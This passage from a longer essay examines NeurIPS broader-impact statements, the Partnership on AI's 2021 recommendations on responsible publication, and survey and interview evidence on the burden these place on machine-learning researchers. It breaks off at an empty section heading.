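The other three risks are wrong conclusions people might draw from the statements. Readers could feel safer than they should if authors listed the small risks and left out the large ones. Authors could think a short section is enough to deal with questions that social scientists find very hard. Prunkl and colleagues compared this to asking ethicists to append a statement on whether a given definition of fairness can be computed. People could also conclude from the rule that individual engineers are the best judges of their own work, or that ethics is something to add at the end. The British research funder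 UKRI removed the separate impact section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to make impact part of the project.

NeurIPS could control several causes of these problems. It had not made clear whether the statements were meant to raise awareness, predict harm or catch unethical research. This seems the most serious criticism, because without a stated purpose authors don't know what to aim for and nobody can tell whether the rule is working. Prunkl and colleagues recommended that organisers state the purpose, explain how they assess the statements, provide examples, involve outside experts and perhaps award prizes. They thought a conference should keep such a rule only if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

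### Writing a useful statement

The Centre for the Governance of AI had tried to supply some of the missing guidance in 2020 with *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*, in which Ashurst, Anderljung and colleagues offered unofficial suggestions. They hoped that assessing impact would, over time, teach machine-learning researchers about governing technology and help them build links with policymakers and other researchers. Five of the guide's seven authors later worked on the Nature Machine Intelligence article, so its long list of risks came largely from people who wanted the rule to succeed. Authors still wanted more help, and when Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, asked researchers what would have helped them most, 92% said examples.

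Suppose a group has trained a model to detect signs of depression in social-media posts. Using NeurIPS's outline, the group might write that the model could help doctors diagnose patients earlier but could also harm people's privacy, and that its errors could cause distress. These statements are true, but a reader could have guessed them from the paper's title.

The group can write a better statement by starting with how people might apply the work and where it could fail technically. In their later article, the guide's authors thought researchers knew these two subjects best. A clinic could run the model on the posts of patients who had agreed to it. But the statement should mention that an insurer or employer could also run it on any public account without the person knowing.

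The group can then work out what the error rates would mean in practice. Suppose the model detects 80% of depressed users but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 50 people in every 1,000 are depressed, it will correctly flag 40 of them and wrongly flag 95 others, so about 70% of the people it flags will not be depressed. The group needs no training in ethics to do this calculation, and a clinic would need to know the result before using the model.

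Hecht and colleagues would also have wanted the group to cite references for these harms and suggest ways to reduce them. The group might propose releasing the model only to clinics that obtain consent, or extending medical-privacy law to conditions that software infers. It should also admit that it can't say how likely insurers are to misuse the model.

### Who is responsible for what others do with research

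All of this assumes that the group is responsible for what an insurer does with its model, which many scientists would deny. According to the University of Waterloo's *When should innovation take an ethical pause* (2014), the philosopher Heather Douglas has heard scientists say "I just develop the technology" and leave its use to society. This attitude goes with an ideal of value-free science, in which researchers keep moral and social considerations out of their professional decisions.

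Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, argued against that ideal from the duty everyone has not to be negligent or reckless. For example, a farmer who burns brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if they never think about the fire spreading, and reckless if they know the danger and go ahead anyway. In both cases, the farmer is to blame for the neighbours' losses, although nobody intended them.

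Some jobs release people from ordinary duties. Defence lawyers don't have to report their clients' past crimes, but this works because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering them. Douglas pointed out that science has no such division of labour. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1947 that scientists should have complete freedom because knowledge is so valuable. Douglas replied that we don't let scientists test chemicals on children, however much they would learn, so we don't value knowledge above everything.

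Douglas also argued that scientists can't leave all the moral questions to whoever applies their results, because some arise during the research. The depression group has to decide how readily its model should flag someone. A lower threshold catches more depressed people but flags more healthy ones, and the data can't show which error is worse. Outsiders could take over such decisions only if they followed the project closely and could overrule the researchers at every stage. Scientists who want to keep their independence therefore have to accept the responsibility that comes with it.

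The objection that responsibility lies with whoever deploys a technology is partly right. An insurer that screens strangers for depression has made its own choice, and the law can forbid the practice. But the researchers may share the blame if the misuse was easy to foresee, just as a farmer who leaves a fire burning isn't excused because someone else carries a branch from it into a barn. The objection is much stronger for general methods, such as a faster way to train neural networks, which have so many possible uses that their inventors can't reasonably answer for each of them.

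Another worry is that researchers may be poor judges of these matters even if they are responsible for them. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, a NeurIPS workshop announcement by Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020), acknowledged the concern that good ethical judgement may require other expertise and other people. Douglas's argument leaves room for this by allowing scientists to share part of the burden with ethics boards and the public.

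Douglas's argument supports a duty to think about harm more strongly than it supports the NeurIPS statement. Douglas wanted scientists to consider consequences throughout a project, whereas NeurIPS asked about them when the work was done. Writing about a harm doesn't fulfil the duty either. In Upworthy Science's *Who's Responsible If a Scientist's Work Is Used for Harm?*, Douglas called it reckless to recognise a plausible harm and do nothing about it. By that standard, a group that describes how insurers could misuse its model and then releases it without precautions may have gone from negligence to recklessness.

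In a later talk, *The Aims of Science and Responsible Research* (2018), Douglas argued that the scientific community as a whole should meet more demanding standards than individual scientists. If so, a conference that makes each author write about harm also has to provide what authors can't easily arrange alone, such as clear guidance and reviewers who understand the subject.

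## The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI wanted other groups besides conferences to provide this kind of support. Its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, dated 6 May 2021, made six recommendations to individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. They covered decisions that the NeurIPS statement had not addressed, such as which projects to start and whether to publish a dangerous result in full.

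Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, Microsoft and IBM created the Partnership in 2016, and Apple joined a year later, according to *Competitor collaboration before a crisis* (2020). OpenAI was also a member, as were universities and civil-society groups. The Partnership could therefore convene the leading laboratories, but it could not compel them to act. It stated in the white paper that the text did not represent the views of any particular member, so a company could belong to the Partnership and ignore all six recommendations.

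### From a dinner to a white paper

The project began within weeks of the GPT-2 announcement, at a dinner the Partnership and OpenAI hosted in early March 2019. In *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe how the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish an invented breakthrough, such as a video generator or a system that found flaws in software, along with its code, training data and trained model.

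The dinner guests noticed that one company's refusal to publish might delay similar work elsewhere by only a few months or years, so the delay is useful only if somebody uses it to prepare. Many also thought it easier to change a project at the design stage than to finish it and then try to keep it quiet. In a survey of 20 researchers after the dinner, some still preferred openness in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some wanted to share risky work only within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, everyone should follow the same rules. The sample was tiny and unscientific, but it shows why the project was difficult, since people wanted a common standard but disagreed about what it should be.

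On its project page, the Partnership on AI described problems that could arise without a shared approach to responsible publication. A laboratory might delay a release to work on safeguards, only for a competitor to launch a similar system in the meantime. A conference that required authors to share data might reject a paper because the team had withheld its training data as too risky. A researcher who kept a discovery private might lose the credit for it. To address this last problem, the Partnership suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the paper that reveals nothing about its contents but can later prove that the paper existed.

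In May 2020 the Partnership held two public consultations with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit research group, to seek wider views. That December it helped run a NeurIPS workshop on the broader impacts of AI research. The programme (NeurIPS, 2020) lists Rosie Campbell, who led the Partnership's project, as chair of a panel on ethics in peer review with Hecht, Douglas and Gabriel, and another on responsible publication in language research with Miles Brundage of OpenAI. Hecht, Douglas, Gabriel and Brundage all later commented on the white paper or its ideas. The Partnership heard from researchers who did not consider social consequences their concern, but the people it thanked by name were mostly already working on the problem.

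This was probably the workshop that NeurIPS's program chairs drew on for their checklist. They announced the checklist in March 2021, before the white paper came out, so the Partnership's discussions may have influenced NeurIPS more than its recommendations did.

### Lessons from bird flu and broken processors

The Partnership studied fields that had faced similar decisions for longer. Its main biological example was H5N1, a bird flu that had killed about 60% of the more than 500 people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between humans. In 2011 two laboratories reported strains that spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do, so the papers might have helped somebody start a pandemic. Scientific American's *Schism over H5N1 Avian Flu Research Leaks Out* identifies the laboratories as those of Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin.

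The US government had set up an advisory board for such cases after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The board advised journals to publish the studies without the detailed methods (Medical Xpress, 2012). In January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary two-month pause in this line of research (Richards, *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*). The board reversed its advice after seeing a revised manuscript.

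The Partnership encouraged AI researchers to consider a similar board, preferably before an AI incident comparable to the anthrax attacks made one necessary. But it acknowledged that the H5N1 case was poor evidence that such boards work. Because the board changed its mind, it is unknown whether the journals would have followed its original advice. A US board also could not have bound laboratories in other countries. The case is better evidence for reviewing research early, because the viruses already existed when the board saw the papers.

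Computer security had a more established practice called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher privately warns a software maker about a flaw. Howard and EFF had discussed this practice in 2019. EFF had raised the problem that there may be no vendor to warn, and the Partnership recognised this problem in the case of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no company can fix. A researcher could instead warn people who build detectors, but anyone can claim to build them, and checking those claims takes time and invites accusations of gatekeeping.

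Disclosure can go badly even when there are companies to notify. Google's security team helped discover Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in computer processors, in June 2017, and the flaws became public on 3 January 2018, according to SC Magazine's *Google, Microsoft and Red Hat dish on the Meltdown Spectre backstory* (2018). Dozens of organisations worked on fixes in secret. TechTarget reported that the software company Red Hat received official word only at the end of November because the chipmakers controlled who could know. Speculation and working attack code then forced everyone to publish in a hurry. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates such disclosures, told the Senate that the problem of disclosure among many companies "remains unsolved".

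AI researchers would usually be in this harder position, with many affected parties and no obvious person in charge. The comparison works better for a defect in one model, which has an owner who can fix it, than for a new capability. Later proposals have mostly used it in that narrower way. For example, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, adapted the security process to flaws in machine-learning models. When Microsoft Research (2025) studied the biosecurity risks of AI protein design, it modeled its approach on security researchers' practice of keeping newly found flaws confidential.

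### Doing research responsibly and answering for its uses

The Partnership focused its advice on downstream consequences, by which it meant the effects on society that usually follow when people apply research. It distinguished these from research integrity, which concerns honest and reproducible results, and from research ethics, which concerns how researchers treat people and their data during a project.

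The group with the depression detector has duties of all these kinds. Integrity requires it to report the model's error rates truthfully and in enough detail for others to check. Research ethics requires it to handle people's posts properly and treat the workers who label them fairly. Even if the group does all this perfectly, insurers could still use its model to screen strangers, which is a downstream consequence.

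The Partnership spent several pages on these definitions because NeurIPS authors had understood "broader impact" in different ways. Some used the National Science Foundation's sense of the term and described benefits. Others thought they had to write only about harms, and others included fair pay for data workers or the reproducibility of their results. An author could therefore write a careful statement without mentioning what other people might do with the work.

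The distinction also shows why review boards for human subjects could not simply take over the job. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) points out that many AI projects go unreviewed because they involve no direct intervention on a person or because they reuse public data. The Partnership noted that privately funded research in the United States may not need a committee's approval.

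The categories overlap. The Partnership also described a research culture in which people rush to publish before their rivals, which leaves them less time to check their results or think about misuse. Campbell and three other researchers continued this work in *Disentangling the Components of Ethical Research in Machine Learning* (Ashurst, Barocas and colleagues, 2022), where they asked which approaches suited which kinds of ethical problem.

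### The six recommendations

| Audience | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 1. Report more about the work in each paper |
| | 2. Make it normal to discuss downstream consequences |
| Research leaders | 3. Review those consequences earlier in a project |
| | 4. Commend people who point out possible harms |
| Conferences and journals | 5. Have peer reviewers assess how well authors discuss consequences |
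| | 6. Set up a separate review for risky papers |

Under the recommendations, researchers would first state how large an advance they had made and why. A team with a new technique for altering video, for example, would name a legitimate use such as film effects and, where appropriate, mention tools that detect altered footage. Readers could then weigh the benefit against the danger of fake pornography.

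The Partnership wanted authors to discuss consequences even when a conference didn't ask them to, but only in proportion to what they had contributed. For example, someone who made face recognition slightly more accurate would cite an existing account of surveillance and write about what the extra accuracy changed. This is a good way to avoid the stock paragraphs that worried Prunkl and her colleagues, because authors have a narrower question to answer and can skip the generic part. But it requires a thorough account to cite, and in 2021 many subjects probably lacked one.

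Authors would also report how much computing they had used. Others need the figure to reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact, and it indicates who could afford to copy a dangerous model. Howard had to estimate this for GPT-2. The figure would also help someone budget for copying a model, though the Brown students managed without it.

To make such discussions normal, the Partnership suggested that researchers hold seminars on the consequences of their work, ask colleagues and supervisors what they foresee, and collaborate with people in other disciplines. It also recommended design fiction, in which people imagine everyday life with a technology that doesn't exist yet. It offered similar prompts on its project page. In one, researchers would picture an assistant approaching their desk in dread two weeks after publication and work out what had happened.

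The main change for research leaders would be to ask about harm earlier, when a project was still an idea. They might have some staff invent misuses while others looked for remedies. If they found something worrying, the team could change direction before spending a year on the work. This would have avoided the main weakness of the NeurIPS statement, its late timing. But outsiders can check this recommendation less easily than the others. Some companies already had internal reviews, and the Partnership observed that they rarely published the details.

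The Partnership also recommended that leaders praise people who identified harms. A researcher who raises a problem may lose a client or a grant, or see a rival publish first during a long review. The Partnership hoped that support from senior people would make up for these losses. Praise alone seems weak compensation for a lost publication. Hecht and his colleagues had asked employers to consider such work in promotions, but the Partnership did not.

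The fifth recommendation was that conferences and journals have reviewers assess the discussion of consequences much as they assess whether authors know the earlier literature, so a thin discussion would count against the paper. NeurIPS had just done the opposite by accepting "no" as an answer on its checklist. The Partnership praised the checklist for giving authors and reviewers more structure but recommended a stricter standard. It also suggested that publishers consider giving authors extra space, which NeurIPS had stopped doing.

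Under the sixth recommendation, experts from several disciplines, rather than the same reviewers, would consider whether flagged papers were too dangerous to publish. They would look for a way to publish them in some form, perhaps by removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to approved people. NeurIPS had begun a separate ethics review in 2020, but the Partnership was more specific about what reviewers could do other than accept or reject a paper.

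Separating the two tasks protects candid authors, who had some reason to be uneasy under the 2020 NeurIPS rules. The Partnership also advised the expert panel not to rely only on the authors' own account. This advice would work only if the panel had the time and knowledge to find risks the authors had left out.

### Six risks in the Partnership's own advice

The Partnership ended the white paper by applying the paper's own method to the paper. It was quite frank about what might go wrong, but for some problems it did little more than promise to watch for them.

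The Partnership acknowledged that considering consequences takes authors' time away from research, and that peer reviewers already had too much to do. It proposed a database of experts who could share the reviewing. This would spread the work without reducing it, and the Partnership conceded that some of the experts might lack an employer willing to pay for their time. Matching the length of the discussion to the size of the advance would probably save more effort.

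Like Prunkl and her colleagues before it, the Partnership worried about resentment and a false sense of security. To prevent resentment, it listed mistakes to avoid, including slow reviews, unexplained decisions, missing examples and rules that senior people did not support. NeurIPS had made some of these mistakes in 2020.

To guard against false security, the Partnership wanted people to reconsider a project's consequences throughout its development. Laboratories can do this, but a conference hardly can, since it decides on each paper only once. This safeguard therefore depends heavily on the recommendation to research leaders.

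The Partnership worried about perverse incentives. Authors might hide serious risks, companies might write about small problems to draw attention away from their main business, and researchers might understate an advance to avoid the longer discussion it required. The last seems unlikely, because a paper that plays down its novelty is harder to publish. The Partnership also feared that a good description of misuse might serve as instructions. It suggested requiring the description for review but removing sensitive parts before publication, which would protect the public but would also hide the warning from some of the people who could act on it.

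The Partnership expected some researchers to see its advice as a threat to free inquiry and openness. People might avoid basic research that has no obvious benefit, although much of it proves valuable later, and reviewers might reject harmless papers they had misunderstood. The Partnership replied that it was mostly asking for more disclosure. It considered wide publication the responsible choice for most research. It reserved redaction and staged release for rare cases in which the risks outweighed the benefits of openness, but it did not say who would identify those cases.

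The last risk was subjectivity. People disagree about which harms matter and how much danger is acceptable, and authors who are not native English speakers may struggle to express a subtle moral point. The Partnership recommended more discussion at conferences and suggested that workshops accept stories or parables as well as formal statements. It pointed to international human-rights law as common ground. That would help with a system built to persecute a minority, but much less with a text generator that someone might use to flood a regulator with fake comments. The Partnership also noted that peer review works even though reviewers often disagree about scientific merit. The comparison is fair as long as authors accept that ethical decisions will also depend partly on luck.

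### The Montreal institute's tougher proposals

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) had sent the Partnership six recommendations after the May consultations. The institute agreed that conferences should require impact statements and that people should think about harm before a project begins. To encourage this, it wanted researchers to publish in advance the results they expected, including social effects, much as psychologists register their hypotheses before an experiment. It also asked for extra pages for negative results, and for a network of peers who would judge AI models by imagining themselves in different social positions.

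The Partnership on AI suggested scoring each paper's risk numerically. Organisers would list possible dangers and weight each by severity. Every reviewer would rate the likelihood of each danger from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by its weight and add up the results. If the average across reviewers exceeded a set limit, the paper could be rejected, sent to a panel of experts or made subject to stricter conditions.

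Suppose the list gives impersonation a weight of 10 and bias a weight of 4, and the limit is 40. One reviewer scores them 2 and 3, for a total of 32. Another scores them 3 and 4, for a total of 46. The average is 39, so the paper passes. If the first reviewer had guessed one point higher on impersonation, the average would have been 44 and the paper would have failed. Any danger that a reviewer overlooks also counts as zero. The method might help conferences choose papers for closer inspection, but it is far too unreliable to justify automatic rejection.

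The Partnership was also interested in risk levels, similar to the biosafety levels that set precautions for laboratories. It listed signs of higher risk, such as making an activity far easier to do at scale or letting a machine impersonate people. Papers with these signs would only receive more scrutiny, and the Partnership did not propose a formula.

The Montreal institute also considered whether tougher rules would create a "black market" in which rejected research circulated without criticism. It thought this unlikely because researchers need recognised publications for their careers. GPT-2 and the Brown students' copy are counterexamples, since neither release needed a conference's approval. The institute argued, more persuasively, that rejected work gets less attention and lacks the prestige of a respected journal. It also wanted publishers to keep a public list of rejected papers,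 with reasons, so that people could check for discrimination, but such a list would draw attention to those papers.

Like the Partnership, it raised the concern that companies might invoke safety to protect commercial secrets or suppress embarrassing results. It also warned that strict norms could shut out new researchers in countries with little AI research, who might not know the rules. The white paper covers that danger in less detail, apart from its remarks on language and culture.

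### What became of the recommendations

The clearest sign of the white paper's influence came in 2021, when *Nature Machine Intelligence* cited it as the journal began to ask for ethical statements in papers that involve identifying people or sensitive data about them (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022, *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*). Liesbeth Venema of the journal had been one of the white paper's main contributors. The Partnership's advice covered every subject, but the journal's narrower requirement could leave out a paper on a powerful text generator.

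Few others followed. At the end of 2022, Srikumar and several co-authors, who had worked on the white paper, wrote that most conferences and journals had yet to start any ethics review. NeurIPS, which publishes a great deal of theory, had an ethics review process, but the leading computer-vision conferences had none, even though their papers are closer to surveillance and policing. Stanford University required AI researchers applying for certain funds to identify risks to society and plan how to reduce them, which is close to what the Partnership had asked of research leaders, but Srikumar and colleagues did not credit the white paper with this.

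In 2021 the Partnership wanted conferences to make authors engage with the consequences of their work, but the 2022 article suggested that organisers might begin with a voluntary process, so that authors and reviewers could practise and would have less reason to game it. The article also called for more research on whether such reviews change anyone's behaviour. Starting with a voluntary process was a sensible response to the limited evidence, but it tends to miss authors who have never thought about the subject.

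The Partnership also tried to persuade conference organisers directly, at a workshop it held for them in February 2022 with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. CIFAR (2022) planned for 25 to 30 participants. In the resulting report, the Partnership and its co-hosts urged conferences to keep sharing their experience. ICML began requiring impact statements two years later, but its instructions for authors do not connect the requirement to the workshop.

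By then the Partnership had turned to a problem it had left for later in the white paper. AI companies often have no clear boundary between publishing research and launching a product, and the Partnership had called for common safety procedures for products. In October 2023 it issued guidance on deploying foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build many other products. The recommended precautions depend on a model's capabilities and how its developer releases it. The guidance addresses the release decision at issue with GPT-2 more directly than a broader-impact statement in a conference paper does, though companies are still free to ignore it.

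The publication project seems to have stopped developing. The Partnership described the recommendations as a first step and invited comments for later versions, but it does not appear to have published a second edition. Campbell had moved to OpenAI by the end of 2022. The Partnership still presents the 2021 white paper as the project's result and still labels its lists of release options and risk questions "works-in-progress".

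## The objection that the requirement is a burden

The Partnership on AI conceded that considering consequences takes time away from research. Researchers had been making the same complaint about the NeurIPS statement since 2020, and some added that they were not qualified to write one.

Together the two complaints make a serious case. A theorist might have proved that a common training method needs fewer steps than previously shown, and still have to check the proof a week before the deadline. The theorist might never have studied labour markets or policing, and have no data on who will use the method or for what. Every other claim in the paper would rest on a proof, an experiment or a citation, but the impact statement would be a guess. Thousands of other authors would be guessing in the same week, using time they could have spent on work they know how to do.

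### Who should do the predicting

Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, objected within days of the announcement. According to VentureBeat, Grosse expected the policy to "lead to trivialization of important issues" and wanted to leave social impact to researchers who specialise in it. He also suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own impact.

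Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, had proposed on Twitter that writing a statement might help authors realise whether their work was worth submitting. Grosse asked for an example of a paper that someone should hold back for such reasons. As Synced (2020) reported, Joe Redmon, co-creator of the object-detection system YOLO, replied that he had given up computer-vision research because its ethical problems "became impossible to ignore". Redmon's case shows that a technical researcher can judge the uses of his own work and act on that judgement, though he did so before any conference had asked him for an impact statement.

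Deborah Raji, then a fellow at New York University's AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that leaving the matter to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". Raji thought people were alarmed because their education had given them no vocabulary for the subject, and that "ultimately it's not that big a deal". At the conference that December, the computer scientist Charles Isbell urged researchers to stop ducking responsibility by assigning such questions to anthropology or political science, according to Fortune's *A.I. needs to get real and other takeaways from this year's NeurIPS* (2020). He also told them to collaborate far more with other people. These are good arguments that researchers have a duty to think about harm, but they don't show that researchers can do it well alone, and Isbell's advice to collaborate suggests that they can't.

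Some supporters of the rule had the same doubt. In a comment on *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, David Kristoffersson called the policy promising, but he did not expect machine-learning researchers to have the training to analyse societal consequences, and he wondered who did. Prunkl and colleagues thought the task was hard even for specialists.

Jessica Hullman worked on two studies of the NeurIPS statements, both led by Priyanka Nanayakkara. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Hullman passed on Nanayakkara's remark that the rule assumes authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone deploys their work. Hullman granted that authors know the details better than most critics do, but found it contradictory to call the consequences too subtle to see without careful reflection and yet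 expect people who had never considered them to describe them well. The assumption holds only for some harms. The group with the depression detector can work out its false alarms before anyone else has seen the model, but has no special knowledge of how insurers behave.

### What 50 researchers reported

Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault of the Montreal company Element AI collected the main evidence on how authors experienced writing the statements. For *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, they circulated an anonymous online questionnaire through Slack channels, email lists and social media. Fifty people had answered when they wrote up the results. Most were academics, and a third were graduate students. About three-quarters had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year, most often in deep learning or theory, and only these people answered the questions about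 writing a statement.

Several comments were scathing. One respondent called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". Another wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Abuhamad and Rheault also noticed what they called nonchalance, with one respondent admitting to not having been "particularly rigorous about it". Others said they weren't qualified, or that their theoretical work was so far from any application that they could only speculate. But some supporters valued the thinking more than the written statement, because the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the impact of their research".

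Overall, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement, and 44% agreed. The question was about framing, so the result doesn't show that a majority wanted to abolish the requirement. Early- and mid-career researchers were more favourable than students or senior researchers.

The answers about effort fit poorly with the angrier comments. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine et al., 2021) reports from the same survey that the vast majority of authors spent less than two hours on the statement, and just under half spent less than one. Almost half said the task was not challenging. Although many respondents felt out of their depth, about 84% wrote the statement within their own group of co-authors. The other 16% accepted or sought outside help.

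Authors were also confused about what the statements were for. Almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would decide whether a statement was adequate, and more than 75% believed nobody had taken theirs into account. Yet 43% were confident or very confident that they had met the requirement.

The sceptics were roughly right about how little the statement counted. *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (Hullman, 2020) quotes a post, published after the conference, in which the program chairs said they had rejected no papers for failing to meet the requirement. About 9% of submissions had no impact section, and most of the others had one of around 100 words. Authors who expect nobody to read a statement will resent spending even half an hour on it, and have little reason to spend longer. NeurIPS could have reduced this part of the burden, without asking for shorter statements, by explaining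 how reviewers would use them, as Prunkl and colleagues recommended.

### Adding up the hours

The survey can be used to estimate roughly how much time the requirement took. NeurIPS received 9,467 full submissions in 2020. The table shows an average of the reported times, based on an assumed value within each range.

| Share of papers | Assumed time per paper | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
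| 45% | 30 minutes | 0.23 hours |
| 40% | 1.5 hours | 0.60 hours |
| 15% | 4 hours | 0.60 hours |

The average is a little over 1.4 hours per submission, or about 13,500 hours across all submissions. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is seven or eight years of work for one person. Leaving out the 9% of papers with no broader-impact section lowers the total to about 12,300 hours. If two co-authors each spent the assumed time, the total would double.

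The burden looks much smaller for a single paper. In a later interview study by Do, Pang and colleagues, an associate professor complained that AI researchers can go from starting a project to a written paper in three months. Even at that speed, one person working full time would put in about 500 hours, so the statement would take less than a third of one percent of the effort. Most projects take longer and involve more people.

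The estimate is uncertain, mainly because so few people answered. Three-quarters of 50 is about 37 people, and the 16% who had outside help were probably six of them. Even if the 37 had been a random sample, the true share of authors who spent less than an hour could easily be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The respondents were also volunteers, and surveys shared on social media tend to attract people with strong opinions. Abuhamad and Rheault did not compare the respondents with NeurIPS authors in general, and acknowledged that the sample was small.

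A few statements that took very long to write could also raise the average a great deal. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, had an impact statement of more than 4,000 words, and some of its authors had worked mainly on the ethical questions. They must have spent far more than four hours on it, but that was their choice, since NeurIPS would have accepted a paragraph.

The total could plausibly be 5,000 hours or 30,000, but it is very hard to derive from these answers a figure that would have held back anyone's research. The stronger complaint is that the hours achieved nothing. A commenter on Hullman's 2024 post asked what evidence there was that "thousands of hours" of work had done more than pad papers, and suggested letting a random half of NeurIPS papers omit the statement and comparing the two groups' effects a year later. Those effects would be hard to measure, but such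 a trial could at least have shown whether writing a statement changed what authors did next.

### Failures of imagination

If authors can't foresee harm, even a statement that takes little effort wastes their time. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) was the first close look at the statements, covering those in 35 accepted NeurIPS papers that were already on arXiv. Its title phrase comes from the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who distinguished failures of nerve in forecasting, where people refuse to believe that something new is possible, from failures of imagination, where they picture the future in too little detail to see what will matter. Boyarskaya and her colleagues thought AI researchers were readily able to believe in new possibilities, and that their failures were of imagination.

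They found that some authors counted only harm from war or mass disaster, while others treated anything that slowed a technology's adoption as the harm. Some blamed future engineers or malicious users for whatever might go wrong. One group wrote that a failure of its method would "confuse researchers or engineers" but have no negative consequences for society. Researchers writing about how to defend systems against attack tended to assume that better defences could only be good.

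Other authors did much better. One statement said that the research could put crowd workers who label and review data out of work. Another warned that a poorly calibrated model could cause bad decisions about risk. Several authors admitted that they could not tell what the effects would be. One paper mixed good and bad practice. It considered effects on researchers, engineers and society in turn, but attributed the danger to engineers who might deliberately misuse the algorithm.

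This is mixed evidence for the claim that researchers lack the training. Some authors do seem to have been unable to picture the people their work might affect. But an author who uses the section to announce that machine learning will revolutionise robotics is advertising, and a course in forecasting would not have changed that. The sample was also small, the study gave examples of each pattern without counting how common it was, and some groups may have improved their statements before the final version.

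Boyarskaya and her colleagues described a deeper problem that training can't remove. In the early 1980s, David Collingridge observed that people can't predict a technology's social effects while it is still easy to change, and that by the time they see the effects, changing it has become slow and expensive. For example, researchers developed general programs to judge whether a product review was positive or negative, and other people later used such programs to predict suicidal intent. It would be unreasonable to blame the researchers for not naming that use, but they could have reported that they had tested their programs only on reviews. That would have warned anyone thinking of using them on a suicidal person's messages.

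In 2021, authors no longer had to write about impacts, but many of those who still did had similar trouble. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) read 231 statements for *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* and found that they repeatedly named the same few misuses, such as deepfakes and surveillance. Authors often seemed to struggle because the impacts depended so much on users and data they didn't control.

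### How computer scientists describe the problem

*That's important, but* (Do, Pang et al., 2023) is based on interviews with 20 computer scientists at research universities in North America, nine of whom worked mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider the unintended consequences of their work, and 18 had already seen such consequences from their own. None looked for them as a regular part of a project. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none.

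They gave much the same reasons as the critics of the NeurIPS rule. One said that colleagues saw the task as something that "just adds more burden on the researcher". A new faculty member felt responsible but "so incredibly ill-equipped to do anything useful about it". A full professor said that junior faculty were too busy to have "enough oxygen" for such questions. Several faculty members assumed that students could cope because they now took ethics courses, while students relied on their advisers to spot problems.

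Some also thought that their university's review board would catch harms to society, which is not its job. Others considered their prototypes too obscure to hurt anyone. One researcher expected hardly anybody to try a demonstration of a language system, but the public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail, and the researcher spent nights repairing it. Do and colleagues also cite an earlier interview study, which found that contributors to open-source deepfake software felt unable to control what others did with it.

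The interviews support the objection's claim that researchers neglect the wider consequences of their work because they are busy and untrained. But the interviews also give the best reason to require statements anyway. These researchers considered consequences in advance only when they had to, for a grant application, an ethics form or a conference statement. Without the NeurIPS requirement, most would have gone on agreeing that the subject was important and doing nothing about it.

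Do and colleagues chose people whose work had led, or could lead, to systems for the public, so their sample can't settle the question for theorists. It is also easier to tell an interviewer that ethics matters than that it doesn't, so the unanimous agreement is probably weaker evidence than the admissions of neglect.

### Theorists and the hope of improvement

Theorists had the best case against the requirement, but it was a very small burden for them. In 2020 they could opt out by copying one sentence from the FAQ, which would have taken about a minute. Even so, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues found that 75% of accepted theory papers had at least some discussion of impact. Some theorists may have been interested in the subject, while others may have worried about how opting out would look to reviewers.

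Defenders of the rule hoped that the work would become easier for applied researchers. Prunkl and colleagues expected many of their suggested improvements to become less burdensome over time, and each year's papers would add to the examples that authors had asked for. Experience seems to help. One researcher whom Do and colleagues interviewed had learned to anticipate problems after running into one. Another recalled an adviser turning down an idea at the start of a doctorate because of its possible harmful uses. The judgement may have taken the adviser a few minutes, and it came early enough to save the student from doing the research.

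But a growing stock of examples also gives authors more to copy. One survey respondent expected the statements to become a formality because authors could look to previous years' papers for "inspiration". NeurIPS dropped the mandatory section after one year, so nobody found out whether its authors would have learned to write better statements or just to write them faster.

Hullman proposed that authors discuss published criticism of similar technology in the related-work section, rather than predict harms themselves, and add their own view only where they saw a gap. Researchers already know how to find and cite earlier papers, and they often write that section early. The proposal suits work on face recognition, about which critics have written a great deal, but it would help much less with a new capability that nobody has criticised yet. The commenter who had asked about wasted hours predicted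 that authors would cite any critical paper they could find before the deadline, and that a few convenient ones would collect citations regardless of quality.

### The burden in 2026

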